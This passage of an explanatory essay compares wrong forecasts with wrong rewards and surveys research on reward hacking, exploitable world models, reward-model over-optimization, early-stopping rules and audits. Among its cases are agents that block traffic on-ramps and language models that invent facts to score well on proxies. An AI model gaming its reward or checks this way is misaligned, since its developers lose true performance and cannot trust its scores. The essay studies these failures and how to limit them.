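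Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if an agent optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that nobody would have considered reasonable. For example, an agent trained to make commutes as long as possible would do badly, but this wouldn't count as reward hacking because longer commutes aren't positively correlated with what the designer wanted.

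They also prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the same policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the reference policy. For each combination of situation and action, let $w$ be its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the reference policy. Then $\chi^2$ is the average of $(w-1)^2$ under the reference policy. The ratio $w$ is the same kind that turned a wrong forecast into a wrong loss, but here it compares two policies, and the agent's own behaviour determines it.

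The reasoning behind the limit starts by splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the reference policy. The remainder averages zero under that policy, so it doesn't bias the designer's comparisons. But a new policy can more often visit situations where the remainder is high. The further it moves from the reference policy, the more proxy reward it can gain this way without increasing the true reward.

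Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. The same improvement in the proxy is less trustworthy when the agent has changed its behavior more to get it.

Moving away from familiar behaviour does no harm by itself. If the proxy correlates perfectly with the true reward, the square-root term is zero and any increase in the proxy is an equal increase in the true reward. The damage in the traffic simulator required both a reward that scored blocked on-ramps incorrectly and an agent that blocked them.

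Small changes in behaviour can add up to large changes in conditions. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy put more weight on saving money on insulin than on the patient's health. Laidlaw and colleagues compare two policies that choose similar doses in any given situation, but one tends to give slightly less insulin. Under that policy, the patient's glucose drifts over time far outside the healthy range, to levels it would rarely reach under the reference policy.

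Learned rewards are harder to place in the table. To train a chatbot, developers often collect human judgements of its responses, fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. The reward model can be accurate for the kinds of responses people judged but wrong about the unusual responses that training leads to. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. When they trained a language model on the proxy without restraint, its true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. They didn't train on the larger model for comparison because they found that strong enough optimization could exploit its errors too.

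We could call the chatbot's case a wrong reward, because its training target is wrong, or a changed distribution, because the reward model was accurate for the old responses. *Take Goodhart Seriously* counts errors from limited data as a form of misspecification, so it would allow both descriptions. More human judgements of the new responses would correct the reward model, but more data would not help with the traffic proxy, because someone chose average speed and the simulator measures it correctly.

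### Agents trained in a learned world

Training an agent inside a world model is the closest AI counterpart to planning firebreaks with simulated fires. A world model is a program that uses recorded data to predict what will happen after each action. Practising on a real robot is slow and can damage it, so developers let the agent practise on the predictions. The reward can be right even when those predictions are wrong, just as a forest agency can measure losses correctly but rely on a wrong forecast.

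*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a maze. The goal is correct, but the world model mistakenly lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. In the real maze, the wall would stop it. If developers ask people which of two predicted runs does the task better, they may choose the three-step run and reinforce the error. The same people would probably choose the other run if asked which is more realistic. A reward model trained on answers to the first question therefore wouldn't fix the mistake about the wall and might make it worse.

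Bhamidipaty and colleagues used comparisons of realism to repair world models. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons, concentrated where the model was most uncertain, raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. Spreading the comparisons evenly raised it only to 93.2%. A program that knew the true rules made the comparisons in place of human judges. The results don't show how much better an agent trained in a repaired maze would do in the real one.

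*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real world. In the two-region forest, the modelled cost reversed the order of designs in this way beyond the even split. The paper proves that when an agent can vary its policy continuously, a world model is always exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same.

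The reversal can be tiny, which makes this result less alarming. The paper also proves a limit on the reversal's size, which depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the model misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability of what happens next. If the agent looks about ten steps ahead, the value of each of the two policies in the model differs from its real value by at most about 0.1, out of a possible total of 10. If it looks about 100 steps ahead, the limit is about 10 out of 100. Planning further ahead therefore makes the same model error more dangerous, because the limit rises from about 1% to about 10% of the possible total.

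The paper also proves that for every exploitable world model, there is a wrong reward that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the real world. The converse is false because, when the reward depends only on the agent's action, a wrong reward can still do harm but a mistake about the consequences of actions makes no difference.

This result resembles the one-way equivalence between wrong forecasts and wrong losses but is much weaker. Reweighting the losses reproduces the actual cost of every forest design, whereas the constructed reward only has to reverse one pair of policies. The proof uses the faulty world model only to get that pair, and the same construction would work for any two policies that differ in true value. It therefore gives little support to the idea that the two failures have the same cause.

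### Robots that practise on video

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a world model for robots. The robot's controller turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A video generator predicts the next camera images, and a trained classifier estimates whether the robot has completed the task. The generator sometimes shows a successful grasp when the same movements fail in reality. If training rewards these false successes, the controller learns movements that work only in the video.

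Most of the tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks that stood in for the real world. Each method had 2,500 recorded attempts for each of four groups of tasks, and the controller began with an average success rate of 40.5%. An earlier method, which treats the video generator as an accurate simulator, raised the average to 50.9% but made no difference on the longest tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. Training the controller directly on the attempts, without a world model, raised the average only to 44.6%.

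Jiang and colleagues raised the success rate to 69.5%. They started some of the imagined runs near critical moments, so the generator had less time to make errors, and they updated the generator with new attempts after the controller had improved. On three tasks with a physical robot arm, the success rate was 51% before this training, 64% with the earlier method and 80% with theirs.

Even the method that treated the generator as accurate didn't make the controllers worse on average than at the start. Tuning was still better than not tuning, as it was with small forecast errors in the two-region forest.

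Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, looked more directly at the effect of false successes. They trained another model to give each imagined clip a score $H$ from 0 to 1 for how unreliable it appears, and multiplied the reward by $1 - \alpha H$. With $\alpha$ set to 1, a clip with a score of 0.5 earns half the usual reward. They kept the video generator fixed, and the average success rate on three groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 56.8% for the method without this reduction.

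The weakest penalty Chen and colleagues tried gave the slowest improvement in all three groups, which suggests that the unreliable clips were holding the controllers back. However, they chose the penalty's strength separately for each group, which may have inflated the final figures. On a physical robot, 32 of 40 attempts succeeded, compared with 27 of 40 before training, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

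None of these robot experiments isolates the effect of a wrong forecast. The classifier can mistake a failure for a success even when the video is accurate, so some of the lost performance may come from a wrong reward. The robots would have to go in the bottom right cell of the table. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' maze separates the errors more clearly, but it only illustrates them and doesn't measure how much an agent loses.

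Some developers now use language models to simulate environments for training agents. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that if these simulations are wrong, the agents will optimize for corrupted rewards. It compares the simulators' predictions with the results of programs that carry out each action. This measures the simulators' accuracy but not what agents trained in them learn.

### Errors that an agent finds for itself

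Training keeps changing which situations an agent encounters. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), which describes another method for training robots on video, notes that an improved controller makes mistakes that differ from those in the data used to build the world model. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that a changed policy reaches.

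Training also favours errors that make a policy look better than it is. If a world model shows a gap where there is really a wall, the agent goes through the gap, earns a reward and does it more often. If the model shows a wall where there is really none, the agent learns to stay away and may never discover the error. Reward hacking works the same way as this exploitation of world models, except that it starts from a wrong reward instead of a wrong prediction. Blocking the on-ramps scored far too well on average speed, so the agents learned to do it.

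Langosco and colleagues, not the agent's search, moved the coin in CoinRun, and they chose a change that would separate running right from collecting the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues designed their test levels in the same way. Both sets of experiments show that a change in conditions can defeat a competent agent, but they don't show how often changes not chosen for that purpose would do so. A random change can also be harmless or even helpful.

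When the agent's search leads it into the errors, developers can find them by watching where it goes. Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 of their 2,500 attempts per group of tasks from the improved controller and used those 1,000 to update the video generator. Chen and colleagues reproduced the method without this update and got an average success rate of 60.9% on three groups of tasks, compared with the 80.8% Jiang and colleagues had reported. The controllers started from nearly the same success rates, 48.7% and 49.4%. But the two teams used different training set-ups, so the update may explain only part of the difference.

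The coin was next to the wall in all of the CoinRun agent's training runs, so recording more of them would not have shown whether the agent had learned to go to the coin or to the wall. Someone had to think of moving the coin to find out.

A forest agency is in the same position when sparks start falling in different places, because it cannot learn about the change from the losses under its chosen layout until the change happens. No layout affects where the sparks fall, but the agency's search can still favour layouts that would lead to larger losses than it predicts, much as an agent's search through a faulty world model favours plans that look better than they are.

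## Does limiting optimization help against both failures?

If a wrong forecast and a wrong reward do harm by the same mechanism, a designer should be able to reduce the harm from either by stopping the search before it reaches the best score. This works in the two-region forest. If the agency stops at 75% of the protection in the busy region instead of going on to 91%, the modelled cost is 1.36 instead of 1.20. But if the two regions turn out to get equal shares of the shocks, the actual cost is 2.67 instead of 6.03.

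The agency that forgot the town gets the same benefit, because its costs are the same at every split. Stopping at 75% also reduces the average squared loss from 2.40 to 1.92 for the designer who cares about squared losses but minimizes the ordinary average.

### Why the last steps are cheap to give up

The tuned design minimizes the modelled cost, so the slope of that cost is zero there and a small step back hardly raises it. The actual cost usually still has a slope at that point. If the agency returns one percentage point of protection to the quiet region, the modelled cost rises by about 0.001, while the actual cost under equal shares falls by 0.53. The argument depends only on the two slopes, so it applies whether the mistake is in the forecast or in the loss.

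Limiting optimization can move the system in the wrong direction. If only 0.1% of shocks come in the quiet region instead of the forecast 1%, stopping at 75% raises the actual cost from 1.11 to 1.34. Stopping there does better than full tuning only when the quiet region gets more than about 3.2% of shocks, so it also does worse when the forecast is only slightly too low. But the agency doesn't have to be confident that its forecast is wrong to have a reason to stop early. If it thinks that either the forecast is right or the regions get equal shares of shocks, stopping at 75% has the lower expected cost as long as equal shares have a probability of at least 5%.

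In this example, stopping early is equivalent to tuning to a different forecast. A designer who expected 10% of shocks in the quiet region would choose 75% as the optimum, and so would one who forecast 1% but counted losses there eleven times as heavily. The same stopping point can therefore compensate for either a wrong forecast or a wrong weighting of losses, but the agency can't choose it well without some idea of how large the mistake might be.

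Whether stopping early helps also depends on the order in which the search makes its changes. Carlson and Doyle remark that engineers often "simply back off from the peak yield", and they recommend this against construction flaws and multiple sparks, but not against changes in where sparks land. In one example, they grew a forest one tree at a time and stopped before the peak. Near the top left corner, where sparks are most likely, many of the trees stand alone in a checkerboard pattern. The method always plants the tree that adds least to the expected burn, so it fills the bottom right corner, where sparks are rare, early and the top left late. Stopping early therefore leaves extra gaps where the designer already expected sparks, and does little to break up the large patches elsewhere. That should help if two sparks land in the top left, but not much if they land in the bottom right.

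### Over-optimization curves

Researchers have measured the effect of stopping early most carefully for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score during optimization.

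They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure the amount of optimization they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's, in units called nats. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely followed

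$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ governs the early improvement and $\beta$ the later decline. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Going 20% past the peak loses only 4% of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization it could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, about the same distance as best-of-60,000.

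Developers commonly keep the model close to its starting point by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A larger set of comparisons gave higher gold scores and less decline.

Gao and colleagues treated the gold model as correct by definition, so their experiments couldn't include cases where the labels differ from what people want. They name this as their main limitation. More comparisons would help a proxy match its judges, but if the judges reward answers that only look good, the proxy will learn to reward those answers too.

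*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline. Developers can also keep retraining the reward model on new judgements. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimization into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that retraining slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time.

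Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the right amount of optimization depends on the data behind the proxy. In their model, the best limit on KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as many comparisons would justify only about 6.2 more nats. The best achievable gain grows even more slowly, with the square root of that logarithm. In an experiment with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this square-root formula explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm did almost as well, while a straight line explained 57%.

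Similarly, an agency with more years of fire data should be able to tune further safely, but only if future fires come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

Some curves have no useful stopping point. Sahoo and Shenk rewarded their legal model for style and tested it at three early points in a 476-step run. It answered 50% of 84 test questions correctly after 15 steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the reward was still rising. With so few questions, the drop from 50% to 44% may be chance. But the model scored about 50% on a larger test before this training, so there is no sign that any amount of it would have helped.

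*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an example with five possible outputs and an initial true reward of 0.31 to explain how this can happen. One proxy overrates two bad outputs that the model rarely produces at first. Optimization raises the true reward to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as those outputs become common. Another proxy overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. The largest error is 0.9 for both proxies, so a developer can't decide from its size alone whether to optimize a little or not at all. In the two-region forest, too, whether tuning helped at all depended on where the designer started.

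### A rule for when to stop

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a geometric rule for when to stop training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and a reward as a direction in the space of these frequencies. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches the boundary of the achievable frequencies, then along that boundary. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving to the boundary improves both, but moving along it can improve the proxy while making the true reward worse.

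Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial environments, such as grids, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so there was no decline to prevent in most of them.

To use the rule, a developer needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose the limit is 30 degrees. Any step within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction is safe, because it can't be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction. The developer should stop when the best available step is more than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction, which is when it gains less than half as much proxy reward as an unobstructed step of the same length. For a limit of $\theta$, the threshold is $\sin\theta$ instead of half.

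The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

The same geometry applies to a wrong forecast, because the probabilities that weight the losses also form a direction. The forecast of 99% and 1% is about 44 degrees from the actual equal shares. An agency that starts with a tenth of the protection in the busy region and applies the rule with a limit of 44 degrees will stop at the even split, which is the best design for the actual shares. If it allows for only 10 degrees, it will stop with about 70% of the protection in the busy region, and its expected loss will be about 2.4. If it allows for 44 degrees but its forecast was right, its expected loss will be 2.00 instead of 1.20.

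The agency that forgot the town is off by the same 44 degrees, so the rule treats the two mistakes alike. But the angle is easier to estimate for a wrong reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from occasional expert judgements of the true reward, which may be expensive but are available before training ends. The forest agency could ask residents today how much worse a fire near the town would be, but it can't get a comparable sample of the next decade's fires.

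### The tails of the error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives theoretical results on whether a designer needs to stop optimizing at all. It models the proxy as the true utility plus an error. Suppose the error is independent of the utility, the utility has no upper limit, and extreme values of both become rare at least exponentially fast. Then weakening the KL penalty can raise the utility without limit. If the error has a heavier tail, some policies get an enormous proxy reward by very occasionally producing a response that the proxy greatly overrates. These policies gain almost no utility, and limiting the KL divergence doesn't rule them out because they stay very close to the original model. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean only that the result is no better than the original model.

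Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They consider selecting only options whose proxy exceeds a threshold, and distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises towards its limit.

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, which approaches its maximum |
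| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the outcome is benign when the goal and the error both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more, whatever their correlation. They also construct a strong case, in which the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the goal is small. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes this case worse. Doubling a high threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter of its value if the exponent of the error's tail is 3, but to about a sixteenth if the exponent is 5, which means a lighter tail. The outcome therefore depends on how the error is related to the goal as well as on the tails.

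The two-region forest illustrates this. Suppose we choose the split at random, with every split equally likely. The error, which is the actual cost minus the modelled cost, then has a very heavy tail under equal shares. It is about 490 when only 0.1% of the protection is in the quiet region. The tail does no harm, because this design also has a poor modelled cost, about 11, and no sensible search would choose it. The damage comes from the much smaller error of 4.83 at the design with the best modelled cost.

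By Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, the forest is a weak case. The search ends at an actual cost of 6.03, which is above the best possible cost but far below the worst. If the forecast rules out shocks in the quiet region, the case is strong because the actual cost grows without limit. The categories therefore separate a shock the designer left out from one the designer underestimated, but they don't measure harm. If the true share of shocks in the quiet region is 2%, the case is still weak, even though tuning costs only 0.02 more than the best design.

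An agency can't check these conditions directly, because it can't calculate the error without knowing the actual distribution. But it can calculate the largest loss each design allows. If no shock can cause a loss above some maximum, the gap between the modelled and actual losses can't exceed that maximum, whatever the distribution. On Carlson and Doyle's grid, for example, the loss is never more than 1. That rules out a heavy tail, but a loss of 1 means the whole forest is destroyed. The calculation also misses any shock that isn't in the agency's model.

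Kwa and colleagues had a similar problem with reward models and measured the tail of the reward instead of the error. For two open reward models, the rewards for tens of thousands of sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the highest-reward text they found in 1% of its outputs would gain only 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. This suggests that the errors are also light-tailed, but their favourable result requires the errors to be independent of the utility too, and they acknowledge that this is probably not the case.

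### A flawed proxy and a limited agent

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make a more general argument for limiting what an agent can do. Their baseline is the best policy someone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. Their fully capable agent knows the environment exactly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Under their assumptions, this agent does catastrophically worse than the baseline unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. If even a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome with an average probability of at most one in a million, the required information is multiplied by at least a million.

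They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit, combined with some restricted amount of optimization, beats the baseline. The only condition is that, among the policies that look equally good to an uninformed observer, some are sometimes better than others.

The result doesn't identify the proxy or the right amount of optimization, and the gain could be tiny. It also covers only wrong rewards, since the agent has no false beliefs about its environment. Marklund and colleagues interpret early stopping as a limit on how much the agent learns about the environment, but an agency with a wrong forecast needs to learn more.

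The two remedies can conflict sharply, as they do for the forest agency that forgot the town. Its forecast was accurate, but if it had wrongly expected equal shares, it would have chosen the even split, which would have protected the town by accident and reduced the cost from 6.03 to 2.00.

### Different remedies

The table compares remedies for three agencies that start with the same tuned design. The last agency makes both mistakes. It forecasts that 1% of shocks will hit the quiet region when the true share is 10%, and it overlooks that losses there are nine times as bad.

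| Remedy | Wrong forecast | Wrong loss | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.03 | 6.03 | 10.85 |
| Accurate forecast | 2.00 | 6.03 | 4.80 |
| Correct loss | 6.03 | 2.00 | 5.06 |
| Both corrections | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| Stop at 75% | 2.67 | 2.67 | 4.80 |

Stopping early is the only single change that helps all three agencies, and for the last one it works as well as a perfect forecast. But it never works as well as correcting every mistake. It suits a designer who suspects a mistake but can't identify it. An agency that knows its mistake should correct it and then tune fully.

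A designer who is unsure of the forecast can also minimize the worst average loss over a set of plausible distributions, but must first decide how wide to make the set.

Audits are easier to arrange for rewards than for forecasts. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained language models against proxy rewards and found that 41–66% of the improvement in the proxy did not reflect better quality. The gold score, which measured actual quality, levelled off instead of falling, so stopping earlier would mainly have avoided wasted effort rather than a loss of quality. Neither proxy checked facts, and models trained on one that favoured confident detail invented facts about things that don't exist in 97–100% of tests. When Wang and colleagues added audits with fines, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected fine.

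A developer can audit a chatbot's answers every day, but only fires can fully test a forest agency's forecast.

This difference affects the argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers need a principled limit on optimizing general-purpose AI because they can't locate in advance the point where more optimization starts to do harm. Developers can't locate that point exactly without knowing the goal or the distribution, but those who can sample the true goal during training can often notice a decline and go back to an earlier version. The case for setting a limit in advance is stronger when failures are too rare to observe or the first failure would be irreversible. Even then, someone has to choose a limit that is low enough, and 45 steps were already too many for the legal model.

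Limiting optimization does little when the weakness doesn't come from the last stages of the search. Less training would not have taught the CoinRun agent to tell the coin from the wall. Similarly, if a crew leaves a gap in a firebreak, the fire gets through whether the agency tuned its plan fully or stopped at 75%. Spare protection elsewhere may limit how far the fire spreads, but someone still has to find the gap and clear it.
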